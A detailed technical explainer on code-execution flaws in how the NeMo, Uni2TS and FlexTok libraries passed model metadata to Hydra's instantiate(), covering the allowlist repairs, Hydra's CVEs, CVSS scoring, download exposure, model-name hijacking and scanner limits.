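After the second line, `settings` is a dictionary with two entries, and `'math.sqrt'` in it is only a string. The third line makes Hydra look up the function with that name and call it. `ast.literal_eval()` rejects the Python code `math.sqrt(9)` but accepts a description of the same call in Hydra's format. `ast.literal_eval()` and Hydra both behaved as documented, and the mistake was to treat the output of the first as safe input for the second.

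Storing JSON text in the header instead would have avoided some of the crashes, but a JSON parser would have returned the same dictionary. The `config.json` route had no second decoding step and was just as vulnerable.

### A call in the user's own script

FlexTok's instructions for loading a local file give users code to copy that calls Hydra directly. The code imports `instantiate()` from Hydra and calls FlexTok's `load_safetensors()`, which returns the weights and the settings separately. It then passes the settings to `instantiate()` to build the model and loads the weights into it.

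Unit 42 writes that FlexTok passes the decoded metadata directly to Hydra. That is a fair summary, but because the work is split between the library and those lines, a reviewer who searched only the library's source for calls to Hydra could miss this one. Anyone who pasted the lines into a program has a direct call to `instantiate()` there, which updating FlexTok later doesn't remove.

`load_safetensors()` finishes reading the file before Hydra runs, without running any code from the file's author. The danger begins on the next line, which the user typed.

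The settings can be stored in two places, so checking one does not show whether the other has been altered. A repository might have a clean `config.json` but altered settings in the header of its safetensors file. A user who loaded the model by name would get the clean settings, while one who downloaded the safetensors file and followed the second set of instructions would run the attacker's code.

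### The three routes compared

| | NeMo | Uni2TS | FlexTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the settings were** | `model_config.yaml` inside the `.nemo` archive | `config.json` in the model's repository | `config.json`, or the header of the safetensors file |
| **Loading call** | `restore_from()`, or `from_pretrained()`, which leads to it | `from_pretrained()` of the Moirai classes | `FlexTokFromHub.from_pretrained()`, or `load_safetensors()` followed by the user's own call to Hydra |
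| **Processing before Hydra** | YAML parsing and a look at which keys were present | JSON parsing, then a coder that called Hydra | JSON parsing; for the header, also `ast.literal_eval()` |
| **What went to Hydra** | The settings for the whole model | One argument, `distr_output` | Particular sections of `config.json`, or all the settings from the header |
| **When Hydra made the call** | Before the model class began to initialise | Before the argument reached the model class | While building the model, before the weights went in |
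| **Format of the weights** | Usually PyTorch's pickle-based format | Safetensors | Safetensors |

All three libraries processed the settings before passing them to Hydra, and this may have given a false sense of safety. The processing checked that the text was well-formed YAML, JSON or Python and put it into a convenient structure, but it didn't compare the targets with the classes that the library expected. The developers were well placed to add that check. The Moirai file, for instance, needs only five classes, all written by Salesforce's own researchers.

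The libraries also had nothing but the target to examine before they called it. Checking afterwards that `distr_output` is a distribution, or that the finished object is a model, catches honest mistakes but doesn't stop an attacker, because the library has to call the target to get the object. So a library has to check the name, or the class or function it refers to, before calling it.

The format of the weights made no difference because the settings take effect first. An attacker's function could run before the loader had put any trained weights in place.

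## How the three libraries and Hydra were repaired

NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok all still use Hydra, but each library now checks the targets in the model metadata against an allowlist before Hydra calls anything, and refuses any that are not on it. Hydra's developers first added a blocklist of forbidden targets and are now replacing it with an allowlist.

Mistakes in a blocklist are harder to notice than mistakes in an allowlist. If a developer leaves a harmless class off an allowlist, a genuine model will not load, somebody complains, and the developer adds the class. Leaving a dangerous function off a blocklist doesn't stop any genuine model from loading, so nobody may notice the gap until an attacker uses it. A blocklist also has to cover functions that its author has never seen, because every package on a user's computer adds more of them.

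### One object can have several names

With either kind of list, the easiest thing to compare is the text stored under `_target_`. But that text is only one way of reaching an object. Suppose that an imaginary module called `geometry` contains this code:

```python
from math import sqrt

def diagonal(width, height):
    return sqrt(width**2 + height**2)
```

The first line imports the square-root function from Python's `math` module so that `diagonal()` can use it. As a side effect, other programs can reach the same function by a second name, `geometry.sqrt`.

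Suppose a developer wants to stop configurations from computing square roots. A blocklist that contains `math.sqrt` would miss `geometry.sqrt`. An allowlist that permits every name beginning with `geometry.` would permit `diagonal()`, as the developer intended, but also everything the module has imported for its own use, including `sqrt`. An allowlist containing only the complete name `geometry.diagonal` would avoid this problem. But a library with hundreds of components would need a long list, and its developers would have to update it for every new component.

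A more reliable check looks up the name first and then examines the object it refers to. Most Python functions and classes store the name of the module that defined them. That module is `math` for the square-root function, whichever name the configuration used, and `geometry` for `diagonal()`. Looking up an object does not call it, so the library can still refuse to call it after the check.

### NeMo: the name first, then the object

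Nvidia combined the two checks in NeMo 2.3.2. According to Palo Alto Networks, whose Unit 42 group describes the repairs to all three libraries, NeMo has a new function called `safe_instantiate()` that examines the metadata before Hydra calls the targets in it:

1. It searches the metadata for targets at every level, so nested entries get the same scrutiny as the outermost one.
2. It passes each target to another new function, `_is_target_allowed()`, which compares the beginning of the name with a list of permitted prefixes. These are the names of packages from NeMo, PyTorch and related libraries.
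3. If the name passes, NeMo uses Hydra to import the object without calling it. NeMo then tests whether the object is a subclass of an expected class, which means that it builds on that class, or whether it comes from a module on a second allowlist.
4. If the targets pass, Hydra calls them and builds the model.

A settings file could name a real NeMo class as its outer target and nest `math.sqrt` inside it. A check of the outer target alone would accept the file. `safe_instantiate()` also checks the nested target and rejects it in the second step, because `math` is not a permitted prefix. If a NeMo module imported the square-root function, the file could refer to it by a name that starts with NeMo's prefix, which would pass the second step. The third step would then detect that the function comes from `math`.

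NeMo tests the name before importing the module, even though the later test of the object is stricter, because Python runs a module's top-level code when it first imports the module. If NeMo tested only the object, whoever wrote the metadata could still run the top-level code of any installed module. The prefixes restrict that choice to packages that NeMo's developers already rely on.

Unit 42 considers the prefix test insufficient on its own, but concludes that with the second test, NeMo calls only expected targets. This is a strong improvement, but the metadata still supplies the arguments, and an expected target may be harmful with some of them. NeMo's developers also had to permit parts of several large libraries because genuine models use them, which makes it harder to establish that nothing on the list can do damage.

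`safe_instantiate()` protects NeMo users whichever version of Hydra they have, because NeMo does the checking itself. It has no effect on flaws elsewhere in the library, such as the flaw in how NeMo reads checkpoints, described in Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026).

### Uni2TS: a short list and an unclear date

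Salesforce's developers had an easier task because the Moirai file described earlier needs only five classes. They added an allowlist and what Unit 42 calls a strict validation check, so only explicitly permitted modules can run. A list of modules can allow more than a list of classes, because a module can contain several classes and functions. Unit 42 does not say whether the validation checks the name or the object it refers to.

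Salesforce deployed the fix on 31 July 2025, but users did not necessarily have it that day. Many people install Python libraries as numbered packages, so they get a fix only after the developers publish a new version and they install it. The repaired version of Uni2TS is 2.0.0. Unit 42 gives the date of the fix but not of that release, so 31 July is best read as the earliest day the repaired code was available. Users can check the version number to see whether their copy is safe, since even a copy installed in August 2025 could be an old one.

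### FlexTok: a new parser, an allowlist and a warning

In June 2025, the FlexTok researchers switched to YAML for parsing the configuration and added an allowlist of the classes that FlexTok will pass to `instantiate()`. They also updated the documentation to warn users that FlexTok executes strings from model files as code, and to advise them to load models only from sources they trust.

Of these changes, the allowlist does the most to prevent code execution. FlexTok's old parser, `ast.literal_eval()`, returned a target as a string, and a YAML parser does the same. The new parser may reduce the old one's risk of crashes, but a small YAML file can still fill the computer's memory. YAML lets a file refer back to an earlier value instead of repeating it, and many such references can expand into a very large amount of data. OmegaConf, on which Hydra builds, limits this expansion by default in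 version 2.4, according to Hydra's *Current breaking changes*.

The warning is still useful after the fix because an allowlist can contain mistakes, and choosing sources carefully also protects against undiscovered flaws. FlexTok is the only one of the three libraries for which Unit 42 mentions such a warning.

The new allowlist does not cover direct calls to `instantiate()` that users had already copied from the old instructions into their own programs. Only those users or Hydra's developers could add a check to those calls.

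### Hydra's first blocklist

Before 2026, the latest stable version of Hydra was 1.3.2, which NewReleases' *pypi hydra-core 1.3.2* (2023) dates to 22 February 2023. That version did not restrict targets, but it added a public function, `get_object()`, that looks up an object by name without calling it, so a library can use it to examine a target first.

By January 2026, Hydra's developers had written a blocklist but not released it. Before importing anything, it checked whether the text of each target exactly matched an entry in a list of dangerous functions. Unit 42 found that an attacker could easily evade this first version by reaching a forbidden function under another name. Hydra's developers stated in their documentation that the list was not exhaustive and that nobody should rely on it alone.

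Yadan returned to active work on Hydra in the months before he took over the project in August 2026, and he opened a private channel on GitHub for reporting security flaws. Private reports, like those Palo Alto Networks had made for the three libraries, give developers time to prepare a repair before attackers learn of the flaw.

### Version 1.3.4 and the flaws that followed

Hydra's developers released the blocklist in version 1.3.4. CVE-2026-68508, which appeared on 21 August 2026, covers all earlier versions. The Linux vendor Red Hat had an entry for the flaw, *Bug 2521165 (CVE-2026-68508)* (2026), in its own tracking system the same day.

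Upgrading to Hydra 1.3.4 does not make it safe to use with strangers' models. NVD describes the CVE as a flaw in versions "prior to 1.3.4", so a security scanner that goes by version numbers will stop reporting it after the upgrade, and an administrator could reasonably conclude that Hydra had become safe. But Hydra's documentation for 1.3.4 still says to use `instantiate()` only with trusted configurations. It describes the blocklist as "defense-in-depth", an additional layer behind other protections, and "not a complete security boundary".

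More flaws came to light within seven weeks. *hydra*, a page on a website that collects CVEs, lists four more for the library, all dated 6 October 2026, among entries for unrelated projects that are also called Hydra. Their titles describe different problems:

- CVE-2026-106442 concerns ways round the blocklist. It belongs to the class CWE-184, MITRE's category for incomplete lists of forbidden inputs.
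- CVE-2026-106439 also concerns the blocklist, and arises because a program could change the sets of names that made up Hydra's policy after Hydra had loaded them.
- CVE-2026-106441 concerns logging, the running record that a program keeps of its work. Hydra sets this up from the configuration, and the configuration could name unsafe callables there as well.
- CVE-2026-106440 concerns Hydra's plugin for Optuna, a library that searches for good settings. The plugin could look up and call a function named in an untrusted configuration.

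The first of these flaws is to be expected with a blocklist. The last two, in logging and Optuna, are more instructive for a developer planning a repair because they did not depend on `instantiate()`. Hydra turned names into calls in more than one place, so a check in front of one left the others open. NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok sent their metadata to `instantiate()`, so the last two flaws mattered mainly to other programs that accept configurations from outsiders.

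Hydra's developers have since released four more versions in the same line, up to 1.3.8, which probably repair some or all of the October flaws. According to pepy.tech's *hydra-core*, which counts package downloads, version 1.3.2 was still the most downloaded in the quarter that ended in late November 2026, with 13 million downloads, or 27.7 per cent of the total. Versions 1.3.4 to 1.3.8 together made up about 65 per cent. These are not shares of users, because the count includes automated test systems, which may download the same package many times a day. But they do show that a great many programs still download a version without any blocklist.

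### The allowlist in Hydra 1.4

With version 1.4, Hydra's developers are changing the approach. The program that calls Hydra is supposed to supply an allowlist, and Hydra then refuses any target that isn't on it. Hydra's documentation uses the word "whitelist", which also appears in the code:

```python
settings = {"_target_": "math.sqrt", "_args_": [9]}

instantiate(settings, _execution_whitelist_="math.sqrt")           # 3.0
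instantiate(settings, _execution_whitelist_="fractions.Fraction")  # refused
```

In the last line, the configuration specifies a square root but the program permits only fractions, so Hydra raises an error without calling anything. The earlier nested example, in which Hydra computes a square root and then builds a fraction from it, would require the program to permit both targets.

An entry can be a complete name or a prefix such as `my_app.models.*`, which permits everything under that name. Hydra does not accept a prefix for Python's standard library or for Hydra itself, so a programmer has to list each of their targets by its complete name. This strictness is sensible because the standard library contains the functions an attacker would want most. Hydra also rejects a bare `*`, which would permit everything.

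A prefix can also permit modules that the programmer who wrote it has never heard of, because some packages let other packages add modules under the same name, usually to support plugins. Hydra's documentation recommends exact names or narrower prefixes in such cases.

In an early design for version 1.4, the allowlist applied only to `instantiate()`, and Hydra's developers called it a target whitelist in the documentation. They later renamed it the execution whitelist and extended it to logging. For logging, Hydra permits its own standard components automatically and refuses others unless the program lists them. This closes the kind of gap that CVE-2026-106441 describes, but it doesn't protect a program that configures Python's logging without Hydra.

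Hydra also checks what it calls more carefully than the first blocklist did. Hydra's *Restricted targets* explains that if a configuration refers to a callable indirectly, Hydra applies the rules to the callable it would actually invoke. Some operations stay forbidden even if a programmer lists them by name, including those that would let a configuration read the variables of running functions, alter existing code or change the allowlist itself. Some ordinary text-formatting functions are also forbidden, because a text template can be written to read a program's internal data. The developers knowingly block at least one harmless use to keep the rule simple, which they call "intentional collateral damage".

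The final release of Hydra 1.4 was not yet out by late November 2026. The latest version listed on pepy.tech is the third release candidate, a nearly finished version published for testing on 25 October. The rules could still change before the final release, since Hydra's developers note that their list of changes is provisional.

| Hydra version | Status in late November 2026 | What `instantiate()` calls | What the user has to trust |
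|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3.2 | Released in February 2023 | Any callable | The configuration |
| 1.3.4 to 1.3.8 | Released | Any callable that is not on the blocklist | The configuration |
| 1.4 without an allowlist | Release candidate | Any callable that is not on the blocklist, with a warning | The configuration |
| 1.4 with an allowlist | Release candidate | Permitted targets, apart from the few that stay forbidden | The program, its allowlist and the installed Python code |
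| 1.5 | Planned | The same, unless the program turns the checks off | The same, or the configuration if the checks are off |

In version 1.4, a program that supplies no allowlist still works, but Hydra prints a warning and falls back on the blocklist. In version 1.5, Hydra will stop with an error instead. A library like the old Uni2TS, whose developers had not thought about the problem, would load models with only a warning under version 1.4, but under version 1.5 it could not load them until somebody wrote an allowlist.

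A programmer can still turn off all checks in versions 1.4 and 1.5 by passing the constant `UNSAFE_DISABLE_EXECUTION_CHECKS`. Hydra's documentation advises against doing this as a routine way to upgrade. The constant's long name makes it easy to find in a code review.

The move will take time even after the final releases, because version 1.4 requires Python 3.10 or newer and changes or removes many features unrelated to security. Research code often stays on the versions it was written for, so some of it will probably remain on the 1.3 line, where the configuration still has to be trustworthy.

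### What a permitted function can still do

An allowlist restricts which functions a configuration can select, but not what those functions do. For example, if a program permits a function that saves a report to a location given as an argument, a stranger's configuration could set that location to overwrite an important document. Hydra would not prevent this, because it does not sandbox permitted functions, or limit what they can do while they run. Its documentation recommends permitting narrow functions written for the purpose. Here, the developer could write one that saves reports only in a particular folder.

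Hydra's logging is an example of the same limit. Hydra automatically permits the standard component that writes logs to a file but does not restrict where the file goes.

The allowlist also has to come from trusted Python code, never from the configuration it restricts. If Uni2TS read its list of permitted classes from the `config.json` file that comes with each model, an attacker could add a function to the list and name it as a target in the same file, and the check would accept it. A developer might make this mistake, for example, to let people who publish new kinds of models declare the classes they need.

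Several allowlists can be in force at once, and Hydra combines them by default. Hydra's *Scopes and application integration* gives the example of an application that uses a framework for training models. The framework's developers permit its models and datasets, and the application's developers permit the application's own classes. A configuration can then choose from both lists, and neither group has to know what is on the other's list.

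This is convenient for a researcher's own configuration but less suitable for a stranger's model. If an application permits all its own classes and then loads a downloaded model, the model's metadata can name any of those classes too. If the application has turned the checks off, a list added by the loading library does not turn them back on. The library's developers can avoid both problems with the option `reset=True`, which makes Hydra ignore surrounding lists and use only the one they supply. A library that loads models from a public website should probably use this option every time.

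An allowlist set for a block of code may not carry over to new threads, which are sequences of instructions that a program runs side by side. In version 1.4, a thread without an allowlist would presumably fall back on the blocklist, so the documentation advises programmers to supply the allowlist again inside each thread.

The allowlist works only if no hostile code is already running, because such code could replace the list or bypass Hydra. For logging components, Hydra also checks that a permitted function has returned the right kind of object, but according to its documentation, this check cannot undo anything the function did before it returned.

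### Who should have prevented it

Hydra's developers and Unit 42 describe the problem differently. Hydra's documentation for version 1.3 states that the configuration must be trusted. On this view, `instantiate()` worked as designed, and the mistake was to pass it untrusted settings. GitLab's advisory supports this view because it includes the condition that somebody else must pass Hydra the untrusted settings.

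A good technical argument supports this position. Hydra is a general tool, so its developers cannot know which classes a forecasting model needs. They could only guess which functions to block, and the flaws of October 2026 show how unreliable such guesses are. Salesforce's developers could list the right classes because they had written them.

Unit 42 takes the point of view of someone who downloads a model and who, before the disclosure, had no sign that the file's source mattered. A rule that configurations must come from a trusted source does little to help someone who does not know that the model has a configuration or that Hydra will process it.

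These positions are compatible, because Hydra's rule is for programmers and Unit 42's complaint is about users. The developers of the loading libraries knew that the settings would come from strangers, and NeMo's code contained a comment to that effect. They still chose to pass those settings to Hydra. They were therefore in the best position to prevent the flaws and bear most of the responsibility.

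Hydra's developers bear some of the responsibility because they added their warning so late. By then, developers at three large organisations had independently made the same mistake, which suggests that the function was easy to misuse. A short warning next to the first example might have prevented some of these mistakes, and it would have taken far less work than an allowlist.

The new design divides the work in much the same way. Hydra's developers provide the mechanism, and from version 1.5 Hydra will not proceed without a decision. Library and application developers each list their own classes. People who only want to load a model don't have to write a list, but they still depend on the library's developers to have written a good one.

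## How many users were exposed and how severe the flaws were

According to Unit 42, models that use NeMo, Uni2TS or FlexTok have been downloaded tens of millions of times in total from Hugging Face, and nearly all of those downloads are of NeMo models. The total doesn't show how many people were at risk, because one person can account for many downloads. Unit 42 found no model that an attacker had altered to exploit the flaws. NeMo's flaw has official severity scores of both 7.8 and 9.8 out of 10, because the two organisations that scored it made different assumptions about how an attack would take place.

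### Mostly NeMo models

In January 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 700 models in NeMo's format from various developers. They included Nvidia's Parakeet speech-recognition models, which Unit 42 counts among the most popular on the site. Salesforce's models had hundreds of thousands of downloads, and FlexTok's had tens of thousands.

Unit 42 gives no separate total for NeMo, but its models almost certainly account for most of the downloads. Salesforce's and FlexTok's models together had fewer than 1.1 million downloads, even at the top of both ranges. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, NeMo models account for more than 94 per cent of downloads. Other users have published adaptations of Salesforce's models, but these would have to be extremely popular to lower that share much.

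Only the EPFL laboratory that helped to create FlexTok had published models for it, so a FlexTok model from an unknown developer would have stood out. NeMo already had models from unknown developers, so another would not have attracted attention.

Some press coverage overstated the problem. Unit 42 reported flaws in the libraries, not a break-in, but TechRadar titled its article *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked*. The article also attributes more than 10 million downloads to the libraries themselves, although those are downloads of models.

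The problem could also extend beyond these three libraries. In October 2025, Unit 42 identified over a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face use, and almost 50 of those libraries use Hydra in some way. Many of them may use Hydra only for settings that their own users write, so they are not all necessarily vulnerable.

### What a download count measures

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the Hub counts only requests for particular files, because a model often consists of many files and counting each one would exaggerate its popularity. For NeMo models, the Hub counts requests for files ending in `.nemo`. By default, it counts requests for a short list of settings files that includes `config.json`, where Uni2TS and FlexTok kept the settings they passed to Hydra.

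Every request for one of these files counts as a download, even a HEAD request, which asks for information about a file without fetching its contents. A program might send one to check whether its copy is up to date, so a researcher who loads the same model every morning could add to the total every day, and an automated test system could add to it far more often. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* confirms that download figures "are not deduplicated by user". Organisations can pay for detailed logs of the requests for their own models, with a scrambled identifier for each user or internet address. Nvidia could use such logs to estimate how many separate users its models had, but an outsider such as Unit 42 could not.

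Hugging Face's download counts can also understate how many users were exposed. A company may download a model once and copy it to hundreds of computers. NeMo users could get models from Nvidia's own catalogue too, and Hugging Face doesn't count those downloads.

The download totals are not entirely reliable. A Hugging Face forum user reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) that the all-time totals of three popular models had fallen by between 3.6 and 10.4 per cent in five days in June 2026. An all-time total should never fall, and a Hugging Face staff member replied that this was a known issue. An error of that size hardly affects a figure as rough as "tens of millions". For scale, one of the three models in the thread, a recent language model called Qwen3.5-4B, had nearly 20 million downloads on its own.

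Even an exact count of the people who downloaded a model would not show how many were vulnerable. Hugging Face knows that someone requested a file, but not whether they opened it, or with which program and version. Some people use Parakeet without NeMo. For example, ggml-org's *parakeet-GGUF* contains a converted copy that runs in a separate program, whisper.cpp, so loading it does not involve NeMo's vulnerable code.

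### What an attack needs

An attack can succeed only if someone publishes a model with harmful settings and a user loads that model with a vulnerable version of the library. The download total reflects the popularity of the genuine models, whose settings were harmless. For example, users who loaded Nvidia's own Parakeet were not harmed by this flaw, even if they used the oldest version of NeMo.

Before the repairs, nearly everyone who used the libraries had a vulnerable version. NeMo was vulnerable for about five years. Users were protected because, as far as anyone knows, nobody had published a model doctored to exploit the flaws.

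People are still at risk if they have NeMo before 2.3.2, Uni2TS before 2.0.0, or FlexTok's code from before June 2025. For Uni2TS, CVEFeed, a website that collects CVE records, recommends "version 1.2.1 or later", probably because Salesforce's record lists the affected versions as "through 1.2.0". But the NVD lists everything before 2.0.0 as affected, so 2.0.0 is the safer minimum.

The harm also depends on where the user loads the model. An attacker might gain little by running code on a laptop with nothing important on it, but the same code on a company's server could reach training data, passwords for other systems and unpublished models.

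### How an altered model could reach a user

The simplest way to attack users is to publish an altered copy of a popular model. People regularly publish their own versions of well-known models, either trained further for a special purpose or compressed to run on smaller computers. Many of these publishers have no connection with a reputable institution, and users are accustomed to this. According to Unit 42, an attacker would only have to add harmful settings to a version with a real or claimed improvement. The original's millions of downloads make the copy more appealing, but the attacker would still have to attract users, since only those who choose the copy are in danger.

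An attacker who takes over an existing name doesn't have this difficulty. In separate research on what it calls model namespace reuse, Unit 42 found that the name of a deleted Hugging Face account became available again. Anyone could register it, create a model with the same name as one of the old ones, and wait for programs that still requested that model. A program that requests a model by name can't detect that the account has a new owner.

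Something similar can happen after an owner transfers a model to another account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so old programs keep working and their users may never learn of the move. If the owner then deletes the old account and a stranger registers that account's name, a model the stranger uploads under the old name overrides the redirect, and old programs load it without users noticing an interruption.

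Unit 42 tested whether a stranger could take over abandoned model names on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two large cloud services that offered Hugging Face models in their catalogues. It found models whose original owners had deleted their accounts, registered one of the abandoned names for each service, and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to Unit 42. When the services ran these models, Unit 42 gained access to the computing environment. It then removed the harmful code. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose owners have disappeared. Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names a stranger could claim.

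These tests did not use the metadata flaws, but they show that an altered model can reach people who chose a trustworthy one. A hijacked account would be worse, because an attacker with a popular publisher's password could change a few lines of settings in the original model, and all its users would receive them with the next update. The download count would then be a reasonable guide to how many people were at risk. Unit 42 does not report either kind of attack on users of NeMo, Uni2TS or FlexTok.

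### How the formula produces 7.8 and 9.8

The official severity scores use version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports computer security teams. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the numerical weights of the answers into a score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* divides the main questions into those about how easy an attack is and those about how much damage it does if it succeeds.

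The damage is the same in every scoring of these flaws. An attacker who can run any code can read the victim's data, change it and stop the system from working. Each of these answers is "High", with a weight of 0.56. The formula combines them like this:

```text
Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56)]
       = 6.42 × 0.9148
       = 5.87
```

The other part, exploitability, is 8.22 multiplied by four weights. FIRST gives these values for the answers that matter here:

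| Question | Answer and weight |
|---|---|
| Where does the attack come from? | Network 0.85, Local 0.55 |
| How complex is it? | Low 0.77 |
| What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, Low 0.62 |
| Does another person have to do something? | No 0.85, Yes 0.62 |

Nvidia described the NeMo flaw as a local attack by somebody who already has an ordinary user's access and needs no help from anyone else:

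```text
Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.83
Total          = 7.71, rounded up to 7.8
```

The formula always rounds up to the next tenth, which is why 7.71 becomes 7.8. If the attack comes over a network and the attacker needs neither prior access nor anybody's help, the result is much higher:

```text
Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
Total          = 9.76, rounded up to 9.8
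```

Severity scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as High, and scores of 9.0 or above count as Critical. The scores of 7.8 and 9.8 differ only because they are based on different assumptions about how the attacker reaches the victim.

### Who assigned which score

The NVD entry for the NeMo flaw, CVE-2025-23304, lists two severity scores, 7.8 from Nvidia and 9.8 from analysts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the NVD. The NIST analysts also classified the flaw as code injection (CWE-94), whereas Nvidia classified it as path traversal (CWE-22), which is doubtful.

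The Uni2TS flaw, CVE-2026-22584, has a critical severity score of 9.8 from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which adds its own assessments to other organisations' CVE records. Salesforce's record had no score when it appeared on 9 January 2026, and the 9.8 was added three days later. The change history identifies the organisation that added it only by a long code, which belongs to CISA in the official NeMo record. TechRadar attributes the 9.8 to Salesforce, while Unit 42 writes that Salesforce's CVE was "rated High severity". The change history doesn't show a High rating, but Salesforce may have given one elsewhere, such as in its own security notice.

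FlexTok, for which Unit 42 mentions no CVE, has no score to compare, although its flaw was just as dangerous.

Other databases often show only one of the conflicting scores, so many people never see the conflict. For NeMo, the security company Tenable lists 9.8, while the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE lists 7.8 with the path traversal label. *CNNVD-202508-1411 Information* (2025), which reproduces an entry from China's national vulnerability database, lists the NeMo flaw's severity as only "Medium". INCIBE lists Uni2TS at 9.8, so an administrator who fixed flaws in order of INCIBE's scores would patch Uni2TS before NeMo, even though the two flaws work in almost the same way and NeMo has far more users.

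### Which score fits the flaws

FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) classifies a flaw in an office program as local when the program opens a malicious document that a separate web browser downloaded, even though the file came from the internet. If the flaw is in the browser itself, the attack counts as coming over the network. NeMo can resemble the office program, because its `restore_from()` function opens a file already on the disk, or the browser, because `from_pretrained()` also downloads the file.

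FIRST's guidance on scoring libraries also supports the network score. A library's developers can't know every program that will use it, so FIRST tells analysts to assume the worst reasonable use. Its example is a library for converting images, which a program might use on pictures that strangers send over a network. An analyst could likewise imagine a website that automatically loads and tests any model its visitors submit. Nobody at the website would have to do anything for an attack to work, so 9.8 would be correct. FIRST also asks analysts to explain such an assumption in the flaw's summary, but the NeMo and Uni2TS summaries don't mention one.

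Most people, however, choose a model and load it themselves. FIRST's rules count this as an action by another person, and neither Nvidia, NIST nor CISA included it. With it, the scores would be:

| Assumption | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Local attack, no prior access, user has to act | 1.83 | 7.8 (High) |
| Network attack, no prior access, user has to act | 2.84 | 8.8 (High) |

The flaws are therefore best described as "high" severity for an ordinary user, whichever view one takes of the network question, and as "critical" for a service that automatically loads strangers' models.

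Nvidia's score of 7.8 matches the first row only by coincidence. Its answers describe an attacker who already has an account on the victim's computer, but an attacker who publishes a doctored model doesn't need one. Under FIRST's specification, analysts should usually choose "None" for prior access when the attacker relies on deceiving somebody, as with a flaw in a PDF reader. Changing Nvidia's answers to no prior access and a required user action leaves the score unchanged, because "Low" access and a required user action both have the weight 0.62.

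Nvidia may not have considered each flaw in much detail. heise online's *Nvidia plugs security holes in AI software* lists seven flaws in five Nvidia AI products from August 2025, and Nvidia gave all seven a severity score of 7.8. Hydra's flaw has the same score, so readers can learn little from the score alone about how these flaws differ.

FIRST also warns against using a CVSS score as a measure of risk. The score does not depend on how many people use a library or whether anybody is attacking it. FIRST expects organisations to adjust it for their own circumstances. If a program includes a vulnerable library but never uses the faulty function, the score for that program is zero. A company that has NeMo installed but never loads a model with it could reasonably give the update a lower priority.

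### Evidence of attacks

As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no model that used these flaws in an attack. It is well placed to find one, and its parent company would have had a commercial reason to publicise it. But Unit 42 does not say how it searched or how many models it examined, and a search of public models could miss one that an attacker had deleted or sent privately to a victim.

CISA's assessments are consistent with this but add little. CISA recorded "Exploitation: none" for NeMo on 15 August 2025, two days after Nvidia published the CVE, and for Uni2TS on 12 January 2026, one day before Unit 42's article appeared. Neither entry shows what attackers did once the details were public. CISA also judged that attackers could automate attacks on Uni2TS but not on NeMo, which is hard to explain given how similar the flaws are.

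CVEFeed lists two public exploits for the Uni2TS flaw, found by an automated search of GitHub, which may make the flaw seem more alarming. One of them is only a copy of the NVD's data, which includes the flaw's number among many others. However, Unit 42 published harmless demonstrations, so an attacker would not have to work out the method from scratch.

Every day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will observe attempts to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. For the NeMo flaw, the estimate on 16 November 2026 was 1.243 per cent, higher than for roughly 70 per cent of the flaws that EPSS covers. For the Uni2TS flaw, it was about 0.1 per cent. Exploit Intel and Shodan both give this figure without a date, and Exploit Intel ranks it above 26.3 per cent of flaws and Shodan above 22.3 per cent.

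On these estimates, the flaw rated critical in more databases is much less likely to be attacked than the NeMo flaw. This is plausible, since NeMo offers an attacker many more potential victims. But EPSS predicts only attacks that somebody will notice. Security companies often have records of attempts to break into public servers, but they may have none of a harmful model that a researcher opens on a private computer. The low estimates are therefore some reassurance about widespread attacks, but much less about a targeted attack on a single laboratory or company.

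## How a poisoned model can be detected or contained

A scanner can search a model's files for signs of an attack without loading the model. Hugging Face's check for dangerous code reads the names in pickle files, so it misses a harmful Hydra target, which is ordinary text in a settings file. Some newer scanners read the settings, but they have to distinguish legitimate targets from harmful ones. An up-to-date library therefore protects users of NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok better than a clean scan does. Loading an unfamiliar model in an isolated environment limits the damage if the other defences fail.

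### What a scanner reads in a pickle file

Hugging Face checks a pickle file by using a standard Python module to read its instructions without executing them, then lists the functions and classes the file would import. For a file that holds the complex number 3+4j, the list would contain only `builtins.complex`. The Hub displays the list next to the file and highlights any names that look suspicious.

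Searching a pickle file for function names makes sense because the file cannot contain a function of its own and has to import one. Deciding which names are dangerous is harder. In CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, Zanki, a researcher at the security company ReversingLabs, criticises Picklescan, the tool Hugging Face uses, for relying on a blocklist. Zanki considers such lists a basic security feature that can't keep up as threats change.

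In *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), Trail of Bits makes the same objection to existing scanners in general. It therefore gave its own scanner, Fickling, an allowlist, so Fickling may flag a harmless model that uses an unusual library. Hugging Face warns that its own scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports as best it can.

### Why the same search misses a setting

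A settings file has no import instructions for a scanner to collect. In this example, both values are plain strings:

```json
{"activation": "gelu", "_target_": "math.sqrt"}
```

The file format doesn't distinguish metadata that can trigger code execution from metadata that can't, so a scanner has to know what specific libraries do with certain keys. For torchtune, the PyTorch library with its own version of `instantiate()`, the scanner would have to look for `_component_` instead of `_target_`.

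The scanner also has to extract the text. For a NeMo model, it must unpack the archive and parse the YAML. For a FlexTok model, it must read the safetensors header, parse it as JSON, and then parse one of the resulting strings as Python text. Even then, antivirus software that searches for known malware may find nothing, because a setting can name a function that is already on the victim's computer.

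### What Hugging Face shows its users

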